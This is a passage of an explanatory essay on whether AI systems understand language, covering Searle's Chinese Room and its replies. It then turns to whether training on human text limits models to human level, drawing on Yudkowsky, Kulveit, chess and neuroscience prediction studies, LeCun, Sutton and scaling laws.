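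Step 6 is also less restrictive than it sounds. Searle compared it to saying that an electric engine must be as powerful as a gas engine to drive a car as fast, which leaves open how the electric engine works. He allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and called this an empirical question. He also didn't say which powers of the brain matter. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks they lie in the pattern of connections that processes information in the right way, and a computer could have such a pattern. So step 6 rules out understanding by program alone only if step 4 has already done so.

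David Chalmers parodies the move from steps 1–3 to step 4, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* retells. In his parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. A running program, unlike one on a shelf, is a physical process with effects. Searle answers that if the machine's physics matters, the program alone wasn't enough, and strong AI is false. That works against strong AI as he defines it, but it doesn't show that any actual computer running the right program would fail to understand.

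### Four replies and Searle's answers

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system does understand it. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

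This answer assumes that if a man doesn't understand something, no process inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland denies that this follows, since parts of our brains may solve equations that let us catch a ball, though we can't solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers wouldn't be true of Searle or reflect his memories. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand is poor evidence that no one does. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this other mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers show understanding is the question in dispute. He also thinks that by such a loose standard a stomach would understand, because it too processes something an observer could call information. The dispute is unresolved,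 because memorizing the rules doesn't refute the systems reply, but the reply gives no independent reason to think that the system understands.

The robot reply puts the computer in a body with cameras and limbs, to supply the grounding that the room lacks. Searle points out that this gives up the claim that a program is enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know that, and to him they are just more symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling paper may be the wrong kind of link between a camera and a mind, and that the failure of one link doesn't show that every link would fail. Nobody has established what the right kind is. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) argues that Searle concedes too much, because the man in the room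 understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it, while a computer starts with none of these advantages.

In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the program copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce thought, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. But some imitations do the real job, as an artificial heart does when it pumps blood. The disagreement is mainly about whether understanding is more like wetness or more like pumping. The water pipes don't settle it, because we no longer have the man's own report to go on, only a feeling that plumbing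 can't understand. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged that feeling by imagining surgeons replacing someone's brain cells with chips, one at a time, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. The person would go on talking exactly as before. On Searle's view, they would at some point stop meaning anything by what they said, but it is hard to say when.

According to the other-minds reply, behavior is our only evidence that other people understand, so we should judge computers by the same standard. Searle answers in one short paragraph that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do, and that the Chinese room shows it can't be just computation and output. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this answer may be too short, since we would presumably judge visitors from another planet by their behavior without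 waiting for a brain scan. It also raises a puzzle about evolution, which can select only for what creatures do. If a creature without understanding could do everything we do, why did understanding evolve? Searle could fairly reply that something had to produce the behavior, and that in animals made of nerve cells it may have been understanding. That still leaves open what would justify denying understanding to an alien that behaved as if it understood.

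### Wright's case from learned structure

In *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* (NonZero, 2024), the journalist Robert Wright argued that large language models refute the Chinese Room argument. Searle's rule book turns one string of meaningless shapes into another without representing what they mean, whereas a language model gives each word a position in what Wright calls "semantic space". In his simplified version, the space has one axis for how deadly an animal is and another for how fast it is. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), which puts the rattlesnake much closer to the scorpion than to the tiger. Real models use thousands of dimensions and learn where to place words during training. Wright told Fortune (2026) that in 1983 he had assumed people would have to implant the connection between words and meaning.

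Wright anticipates the objection that such a map relates words only to other words, and answers that newer models also take in images. Someone can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is, and get the right answer along with a recipe. He proposes defining understanding as using information-processing structures that work like those human brains use when people understand. He thinks that, by this definition, language models have some elements of understanding and will gain more.

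A defender of Searle can put the language model in the room. The rule book would then list the model's weights, and the man would multiply and add as it directs. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion such steps for each token, which would take him more than 6,000 years at one step a second. But in principle he could do it. Wright's whole map would be in his notes, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle made much the same point about neural networks in 1990, when he replaced the room with a "Chinese gym" full of people who each do the work of one unit in the network and know no Chinese.

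So learned structure strengthens the systems reply, but it doesn't rescue strong AI from the thought experiment, as Wright believes it does. With a plain list of rules, it was hard to say what in the room might understand Chinese if the man didn't. The learned structure is a candidate, and it affects the answers.

The defender can also deny that the map contains meanings. Searle imagined the bored man reading the Chinese symbols as chess moves while a woman at the window reads them as stock-market predictions, and asked which meaning the system has. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a match between a model's inner states and the world doesn't prove that the model represents the world, since two models can have similar inner geometry while responding to different properties of their input.

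The chess example is less convincing for a system with more structure. A reading of the symbols as chess would have to make sense of every answer the system would give to every possible question, and it is hard to believe that any natural reading could. More than one reading may still fit, as with the compass words, until something like a camera narrows the choice. Searle would say that the camera only adds more symbols, the same answer he gave to the robot reply.

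Chang-Eop Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), makes a more careful case than Wright. Kim argues that Searle's conclusion seems obvious because we picture a fixed rule book, written by someone else, in which "mountain" and "river" are unrelated. Today's models don't work like that, so the conclusion needs a new argument, though Kim doesn't say it is false. Kim also divides understanding into three parts: capturing the structure of the world, having some access to one's own inner states, and having experiences. The man in the room has plenty of experience but, where Chinese is concerned, almost nothing of the first two parts, while a language model might have much of those two and little or no experience.

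### Grief, love and a peppercorn

The Chinese Room argument in Searle's 1980 paper doesn't depend on consciousness at any step, as Wright says, though he is wrong that the paper never mentions it. By 2010 Searle was describing his conclusion as one about consciousness, and he held that a mental state can be about something only if it could become conscious. Someone could accept the Chinese Room argument and reject that requirement, or could think that understanding needs experience for reasons unrelated to symbols.

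Chen and colleagues give several such reasons. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't had a certain experience, not that she has the wrong definition of the word. Truly understanding a grieving person may require knowing what grief feels like. And someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times as big as the Earth by volume may still learn something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn.

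A program with no experiences could work out that if the Sun were a bowling ball, the Earth would be the size of a peppercorn. The Sun has about 1,300,000 times the Earth's volume, and the cube root of that is about 109, so if the Sun were 22 centimeters across, the Earth would be about 2 millimeters across. A machine may not need to picture this if the picture helps people only by making such facts easier to use. But if the picture also gives people a further kind of understanding, calculation can't supply it.

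Chen and colleagues also suggest a weaker role for experience. Perhaps nobody can build a good inner model of love without having felt it, but the model itself constitutes the understanding. Researchers can test this version, because if it is true, a system that has never felt anything should have a worse model. For color, the evidence for it is mixed at best, since people blind from birth reason about color much as sighted people do.

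The feeling of insight, the "aha" when something suddenly makes sense, is a weaker candidate. As Chen and colleagues note, people's sense that they understand is not a reliable guide to whether they do. A student can leave a lecture feeling that it all made sense and then fail the first exercise. People may also understand something without feeling that they do. The philosopher Larry Hauser objects that Searle goes from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", when the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. That is hard to believe of someone who can't say what the Chinese word for hamburger means, but Hauser is right that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. These mismatches are a reason not to equate understanding with the feeling of it. They don't affect the examples of grief and love, where the experience is part of what there is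 to understand.

### Why nobody can test for it

An examiner can test an ability by setting new problems, and a researcher can test for an internal model by changing a network's inner states. But there is no widely accepted measure of conscious experience, or even an accepted account of what to measure. We judge whether other people have experiences by relying on what they tell us and on their being built like us.

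A language model isn't built like us, and its statements about itself are weak evidence about whether it is conscious. Its training text contains many descriptions of grief, love and insight, and training on prediction rewards it for producing similar text whether or not it feels anything. Further training can then teach it to claim feelings or deny them. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an exchange from 2024 in which ChatGPT first said that it understood English words and later agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense". The denial is no better as evidence than the claim. Removing descriptions of feelings from the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that then said nothing about experience might only lack the words for it.

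Kim points to studies in which a model's reports about itself depend on its inner states. These are better evidence than a transcript, because they show that the model isn't just repeating what people say about themselves. But they are evidence only that the model has access to its inner states, and those states could cause its reports without the model feeling anything.

Brain research might indirectly help answer whether a machine could be conscious. Some work on anesthesia suggests that people lose consciousness when the flow of information between areas of the cortex breaks down. If consciousness depends on a pattern of information flow, a machine could in principle have it, while Searle's view gains support if consciousness depends on the chemistry of nerve cells. But researchers can study consciousness in people partly because patients can say afterwards whether they were awake. Applying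 the results to a machine means assuming that what holds for brains also holds for machines.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the possibility that if no test can detect "real" understanding, it makes no difference to anything we use language for. But people do seem to care about it. Chen and colleagues describe an "artificial empathy paradox", in which users stop valuing an AI's empathy once they recognize it is artificial.

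### No ceiling on what the room can do

In Searle's Chinese Room, the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's from the start, and the argument depends on this. Searle never argued that computers would perform badly. He says that a system can have human capacities without its states being about anything. His example is his adding machine, which calculates but understands nothing. Citing the Chinese Room to predict that language models will fail at some task therefore misuses it, and for the same reason no success at any task could refute it.

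The difference between simulating something and duplicating it also doesn't limit intellectual work. A simulated storm won't water a field, but a farmer can use it to predict rain. If a program that understands nothing prints a valid proof, the theorem is still proved. A system could therefore lack understanding in this sense and still have no limit on the intellectual work it can do.

The weaker view, that experience is necessary for building certain inner models, is the exception because it can be checked with ordinary tests. If it is right, a system that has never felt grief might always give worse advice to the bereaved than a wise friend would. Judges could compare the advice without knowing who wrote it.

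## The case that human text sets no ceiling at human level

Searle allowed that a machine with no understanding might answer questions as well as any person. Many people doubt that a language model could ever do better than that, for a reason unrelated to consciousness. They think the training objective sets a ceiling at human level, because it teaches the model to continue text as the people who wrote it would.

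The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered this argument in a post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued mainly that predicting a particular text can take much more ability than writing it.

### Writing "21 = 3 × 7" and predicting it

Suppose a writer picks two different primes from 2, 3, 5 and 7, multiplies them, and writes down the product followed by the two primes, smaller one first. For 3 and 7, the writer does one multiplication and writes "21 = 3 × 7". A model that predicts this line from left to right has to factor 21 to predict the "3" after "21 =".

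The six possible lines have the products 6, 10, 14, 15, 21 and 35. A model that ignores the product can learn only how often each prime appears. Two of the six lines have 3 as the first prime, so the model gives "3" a probability of one third, for a penalty of 1.58 bits. 5 and 7 are equally likely after the 3, which adds 1 bit. A model that can factor gives both primes a probability of 1 and has no penalty. The product determines the primes, so their entropy given the product is zero, and all 2.58 bits are KL divergence, which a better model can remove.

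With larger primes, as in Cao and Vempala's example, the two tasks differ much more in difficulty. If the primes have 300 digits, a model that can't factor the product incurs a log loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to factor such numbers, and probably no efficient predictor can. The example is meant to show that log loss still rewards improvement after the model becomes as able as the writer.

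Yudkowsky contrasts prediction with another way of training, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network is an imitator and can pass with any realistic line, so it could choose 3 and 7 first and then write "21 = 3 × 7". A predictor has to get that particular line right.

More ordinary text can have the same structure. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model that predicts the results section has to work out what would happen. A journalist reports yesterday's events, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives an example, credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of doctors facing a new disease. They can write down that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever without having any theory of the disease.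 A model can begin by using how often "cough" and "fever" appear together, but to keep improving its predictions it would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors has.

### Getting the ability into the output

Even a perfect predictor need not write better than people do. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make. She is less error-prone than the person she plays, but the audience still hears that person's mistakes. To use a model's greater ability, people have to get it to produce something other than typical human text.

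Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested that a language model might exceed human performance if asked what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him where the model would get that insight, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He reasoned that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas produce their words, so a model that predicts the words well enough must have learned how people think. It could then combine traits that no real person has together. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

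The weak point is that prediction training never checks the answer. The data contains nothing by this imaginary person, so a model that plays them as a movie genius, full of confidence and jargon, has no higher loss than a model that plays them well. Experiments are needed to show whether models extrapolate in the useful way. Sutskever's view of how to make progress has also shifted. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. That is compatible with his earlier claim, since an objective that sets no ceiling at human level can still be a slow way to get past it.

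In the essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus had already distinguished the model from the characters it plays. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* recounts that the essay appeared in September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Janus compares a trained model to the laws of physics, and the speakers in its text to the things those laws govern. The same model can write both a professor and a fool, just as the same physics applies to a genius and a rock. On this view, what a model can learn from text is limited by what all the text together reveals about the world, not by the ability of its best author. A foolish answer may then show only that the prompt called for a foolish character. This is a fair warning about tests of base models, but it also makes the claim hard to refute, because someone can always blame a failure on the character. The claim is useful only if someone can find a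 prompt that brings out the better performance.

Chess offers such a prompt. Suppose a model learns from game records that name the winner before listing the moves, so that someone can write "White wins" and let the model continue. Suppose also that in some position, weak players with the white pieces find the best move 20% of the time and win 90% of those games, but win only 40% of the games in which they play something else. White then plays the best move and wins in 18% of all games from that position, and plays another move and wins in 32%, so the best move appears in 18/50, or 36%, of the games White wins. To predict this correctly, the model has to estimate how much the move improves White's chances, which most of the players couldn't do.

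The improvement from 20% to 36% is real but far from the superhuman play some supporters expect. Weak players also win after bad moves because their opponents blunder too, and a good predictor will include those games in its estimate.

### Kulveit's objections

Yudkowsky's post also makes the stronger claim that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human, which he calls "naked mathematical truth". In a reply under the post, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed that human text sets no ceiling at human level but thought the claim was a bad argument for that conclusion.

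Like Alexander, Kulveit points out that brains also work partly by prediction. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an essay he cites, compares the two kinds of prediction term by term, with sensory input in place of the next token. In the abstract, perfectly predicting the light that reaches a person's eyes would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. For example, a friend of Kulveit's helped analyze data from the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, and had to predict what those collisions would produce. Yudkowsky's comparison works only if the model has to do its task almost perfectly while the human does theirs as well as humans usually do.

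Holding people and GPT-4 to the same kind of standard doesn't rank them either. In 2023 GPT-4 predicted text better than people could but couldn't do what people do. Kulveit's phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no person can remember, but that doesn't make the phone more intelligent than a person.

Yudkowsky replied with a narrower claim, that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He said the post was aimed at people who think training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong but thought parts of the post's reasoning didn't support its conclusion. Kulveit seems right about the comparison, but the narrower claim doesn't need it. The line "21 = 3 × 7" is enough to show that writing a text and predicting it are different tasks.

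Kulveit's other objection is more important for the question of ceilings. We can infer very little about what a trained system will achieve from the best possible score on its task. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and would gain a lot by succeeding, but we can't conclude anything about their abilities from that. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine someone making up nonsense words and a mind that gives the next one, "mongo", a probability of 20%. Kulveit thinks a mind that could do this would be closer to a god than to any system people might build. A real network has limited size and computation, so training will direct them to whatever reduces the loss most, and predicting a random-looking word is a poor use of them.

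A commenter in the later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defends the argument by focusing on whether a model that has already reached human level could lower its loss further by becoming more capable, rather than on the lowest possible loss. The results sections of papers suggest that it could. This is the best version of the argument, and it refutes the claim that the objective itself stops rewarding improvement at human level. It doesn't show how much the loss would fall as capability grows, and rare skills may give training only a weak signal. The argument needs tasks that people do badly and that a real network can learn, which excludes large primes and nonsense words because no feasible network would make progress on them.

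Another reader of the post objected to its title because knowing the training task doesn't tell us whether the finished network is a predictor, an imitator or a simulator. The title is another example of the redescription fallacy, this time from the side that expects a lot from prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since stated the conclusion more cautiously. They say in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training on human text is not a "fundamental limitation", but that nobody knows whether language models will learn enough to automate scientific progress.

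### Guessing the next token

People are worse at predicting the next token than even small language models. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in passages of web text, showing them the right answer after every guess. Across 18,530 guesses, the participants averaged 29% accuracy, while GPT-3 got 56% right. GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every person. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

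Tokens are unfamiliar units for people, and the gap was much smaller on tokens that were whole words. The researchers also wanted to compare the probabilities people and models give, because the log loss depends on those and not just on the top guess. Nobody can write out probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed people the true next token beside one suggested by GPT-2 and asked how likely each was to be the real one. People did worse than small versions of GPT-2, but this method penalizes anyone who is bad at expressing confidence in percentages, and it covered only 120 cases.

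These models are now very old, and newer ones have a much lower log loss. The result still matters because GPT-2 predicted web text better than people could, yet any of those people could write a more coherent page. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that readers wouldn't notice. So a model can be superhuman at prediction and far below human level at nearly everything else. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better partly because they store more general knowledge than a person does, and that they could still be poor at planning.

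### Chess models that outplay their teachers

It would be more impressive for a model to beat its sources at something they were trying to do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict the next character in records of online chess games. The networks saw only the moves and results, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Three networks learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The team measured each network's strength in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

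The first two networks reached ratings of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 above an opponent can expect about 93% of the points, so the first network would easily beat anyone it had learned from. It played this well only at a temperature close to zero, where the program nearly always plays the move with the highest probability. The team proved that, in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to have produced any given move, a program that draws moves from the unaltered probabilities can't do better than the best player, because it plays like a random member of the group and its expected result is the group's average.

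Sampling at a low temperature works like taking a vote among the players. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest make six different mistakes, 10% each. A program that draws from these probabilities plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and at 0.1 practically always. No single player needs to be that reliable, as long as their mistakes differ. But if the other 60% all make the same mistake, a program sampling at a low temperature will make it almost every time.

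In the real games, a low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the vote mostly prevents blunders at key moments.

The third network didn't surpass its 1500-rated sources. The team found less variety in the moves of stronger players and suggests that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. It may also be that a network of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500, since the other two stopped there as well. The team says that the gain from averaging comes from removing errors and isn't evidence that a model could find solutions beyond human experts.

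A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?*, an earlier post on the same question, reports something similar about the Maia chess programs. Each program learns from players at one rating, and the weaker programs play much better than the players they learned from. As another possible reason for this, the commenter suggests that some human mistakes come from quirks of human minds, and a network without those quirks may fail to learn those mistakes.

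### Specialists and combined facts

A model can also outperform its sources without voting if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each averages 60% over both. If each wrote 90% of the text in their own field, a model that drew its answers from them in those proportions would be right 84% of the time in each field (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), even without low-temperature sampling. If each wrote half the text in both fields, the model would be right 60% of the time.

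Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and call the voting effect skill denoising. They tested both by inventing a world of fictional people and places, simulating experts who each knew some of the facts about it, and training GPT-2 on the experts' text. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes, the model got over 80% right at a temperature of zero. When there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew, the model got close to 100% right, even if each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

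In both cases somebody already knew the answer. The harder case, which the researchers call skill generalization, is a question that no source could answer. One expert might know which firm Ann works for, and another might know which city the firm is in, but neither knows the city where Ann's employer is based. The researchers trained a larger model, with a billion weights, on the single facts and on 80,000 combined facts, each within a single expert's knowledge. It learned the single facts almost perfectly. On new combinations across experts it got 34% right, while simple shortcuts based on which names appear together got 20%. Rewording the single facts in various ways raised the model's score to 37%.

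When the model could write out the middle step, the name of the firm, it got more than 60% right. One of the experts knew each step, so the problem was again one of selection. This suggests that a model can have all the pieces of an answer and still often fail to combine them without writing out the steps. Combining what two experts know is also modest progress beyond the sources, since a person who read both could answer easily. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out skill discovery, in which a model would learn to do something that isn't a selection or combination of what its sources could do.

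### Predicting the results of experiments

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) directly tested Yudkowsky's example of the results section in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took 200 summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and made a second version of each with a different outcome, such as a brain region becoming less active instead of more active. They asked 171 neuroscientists to pick the real version. A model's choice was the version to which it assigned the higher probability, so the test measured the skill that prediction trains and needed no clever prompt.

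The models averaged 81.4% and the neuroscientists 63.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Counting only answers from the fifth of neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on each question raised the human average to just 66.2%. Models with 7 billion weights, which are small by today's standards, did about as well as larger ones. Base models did better than versions trained further for conversation, so in this case the ability came from prediction, and the further training seems to have weakened it.

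The researchers found no signs that the models had memorized the papers. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in draft. Their scores fell sharply when they were given only the altered sentences, without the background and methods, so they were using the description of the study and not just detecting awkward edits.

This is the best of these results for Yudkowsky's side, because the scientists who wrote the summaries learned the outcomes from their experiments, while the models had to predict them. But the models only had to choose between two given outcomes, which is much easier than predicting what an experiment will find without being given options. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that models trained on text written backward also did very well, and concluded that language models are general pattern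 learners. So a model may beat experts by picking up faint patterns across thousands of papers, without reasoning from method to result as a scientist would.

Predicting the news is becoming another test. AGI Friday reports that Scott Alexander believes AI has matched superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events. Alexander will concede that he was wrong if AI hasn't gone well past the best of them within one or two years. AGI Friday's author finds it hard to give AI more than a 15% chance of doing so. Even if it does, that won't show what training on prediction can do by itself, because today's leading models have also had further training. A reader's 2024 review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had already called the question of a purely predictive model academic for this reason.

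## The case that learning from human text runs out

Training on the text people have may not take models past human level, even if, as Yudkowsky argues, prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond that point. *Quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that scaling up current methods may not bring a model anywhere close to perfect next-token prediction.

Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *On the future of language models*, argues that base models naturally scale to near human level, but not far past it, because they emulate what people write. A model that explains physics badly can learn from the many better explanations in its training text. Once it matches the best of them, more text of the same kind has nothing better to copy, so progress should slow until developers add something else, such as further training.

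A limit at human skill is plausible for legal advice or essays, where the quality of the text depends on the writer's ability. It is less plausible for text whose content depends on something else, such as the measurements and program output that are common on the web. A network trained on a weather station's readings, for example, need not be limited to human skill in forecasting. The neuroscience summaries in the study by Luo and colleagues are an intermediate case, since people wrote them but the findings came from experiments.

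### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the trouble is relying on text in the first place. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised about $1 billion to build an alternative. In January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, he put the success of language models down to the fact that "language is easy". Systems that pass the bar exam haven't given anyone a domestic robot, or a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. (Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but only within limits.)

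LeCun's best-known argument is that "a four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs," as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read, and that a child takes in about as much through the eyes in four years.

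But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. LeCun's figure is about 1.7 megabytes per second that a child is awake. At that rate, a child staring at the ceiling for an hour takes in 6 gigabytes, as much as in 24 years of reading at the pace he assumes. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. They still have other senses, but this suggests that the volume of data reaching the eyes isn't what makes people intelligent.

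LeCun has a better argument, about predicting details. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is limited. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for the next frame of a video. The number of possible frames is at most part of the difficulty, since there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and language models handle them by predicting one token at a time. The bigger problem is that most of what happens in a video is unpredictable. When a bottle of water falls, anyone can predict a splash, but nobody can predict where each drop will land. If a program has to predict every pixel, nearly all of its loss comes from the drops, and learning that bottles fall barely lowers that loss.

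LeCun's alternative is called JEPA, for "joint-embedding predictive architecture". One network turns the scene into a simpler representation, and another predicts the next representation, which leaves out the drops. JEPA still learns by prediction. LeCun objects only to predicting raw sensory input in full, and he accepts that full prediction is "not too much of a problem" for language.

LeCun also says that language models lack a world model, which he defines more narrowly than most researchers who look inside networks. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes a lecture in which he asks for a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. Such a system can plan by predicting the results of actions before taking any. Othello-GPT keeps track of a board as moves change it, so prediction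 training can produce at least part of this for a very small world. LeCun has a stronger case about the physical world, where models trained on text match human ratings worst on words for bodily action.

His verdict also applies only to what he calls a "pure" language model. He agrees that a system can search for an answer if a language model proposes many candidates and a second network rates them, but he no longer counts it as pure. He grants, too, that a computer can run programs and check proofs, which lets a system rate its own work. Success in mathematics is therefore compatible with most of what he says about text. (He argues separately that errors build up as a model writes, which is not a claim about the data.)

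### Imitation without goals or feedback

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to imitation itself. In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argued that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. A chess program that loses gets evidence that it played badly, but nothing in a language model's training defines the right thing to say, because the model has no goal. In Sutton's view, without a goal there is no truth for the model to know.

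Patel replied that a model in training does predict the next token and adjusts when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds, and that a finished model doesn't change when something unexpected happens. He is right that its weights stay fixed, although it can use new text in the conversation. His sharp line between what people say and what happens is harder to defend, because people often write down what happened, and base models recognized real neuroscience results better than experts did.

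In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton (2025) expect human data to run out first in mathematics, coding and science, where most of the sources that could still improve a strong system are already in use or soon will be. They also argue that human data can't contain theorems or scientific breakthroughs that don't exist yet. They propose that systems learn from the results of their own actions instead. For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, and a system that designs materials could learn from their measured strength.

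They argue that preference training doesn't solve the problem, because a system that learns from raters can't discover a strategy the raters fail to appreciate. They call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling".

They illustrate the limits of text with history. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them. The example is convincing for physics. The writings of 1725 contain no measurements of the light that atoms give off, and without them even a perfect reader would have had little reason to invent quantum mechanics. The example is much less convincing for mathematics, because a new theorem follows from axioms already in the textbooks and finding it requires derivation rather than observation.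 Sutton similarly told Patel that mathematics is different because it involves computing consequences, while the empirical world has to be learned.

Learning from experience may be able to build on imitation rather than replace it. Silver and Sutton's own example is AlphaProof, a program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. This seems to support Patel, who thinks imitation makes a system good enough to get some answers right, after which it can learn from experience. Sutton replies that people who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it and lose to those who rely on experience and computation. His point is about researchers' habits, and it doesn't show that a model trained on text is unable to learn from experience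 afterwards. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but didn't lead civilization to a dead end.

### Skills too rare to change the average

Even if the text contains what a model needs, training may barely reward learning it. Suppose one token in ten million calls for some difficult skill, such as finding the key step of a proof, and mastering the skill saves 10 bits on each of those tokens. The average loss then falls by a millionth of a bit per token. If one token in twenty is a comma, the model would gain five times as much by saving a ten-thousandth of a bit on each comma. A network of limited size may therefore use up its capacity on small improvements in predicting common tokens.

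Researchers can predict the average loss itself quite well. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted this formula, usually named after their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the log loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, using natural logarithms. Multiplying a loss by 1.44 converts it to bits. The second term is the extra loss from limited network size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. Halving the third term takes about 12 times as much text. The formula's main practical lesson was that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used. The formula is now out of date because developers have changed their data and methods many times, but its shape still helps to explain the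 dispute.

| Training text | Extra loss from limited text | Times the rare skill comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 0.24 bits per token | 140,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.12 bits per token | 1.5 million |
| 300 trillion tokens | 0.05 bits per token | 30 million |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the data behind the formula, so it is only a rough guide. But 0.05 bits is still 50,000 times what the rare skill saves, so a loss curve that looks almost flat could hide a great many skills that a model hasn't learned.

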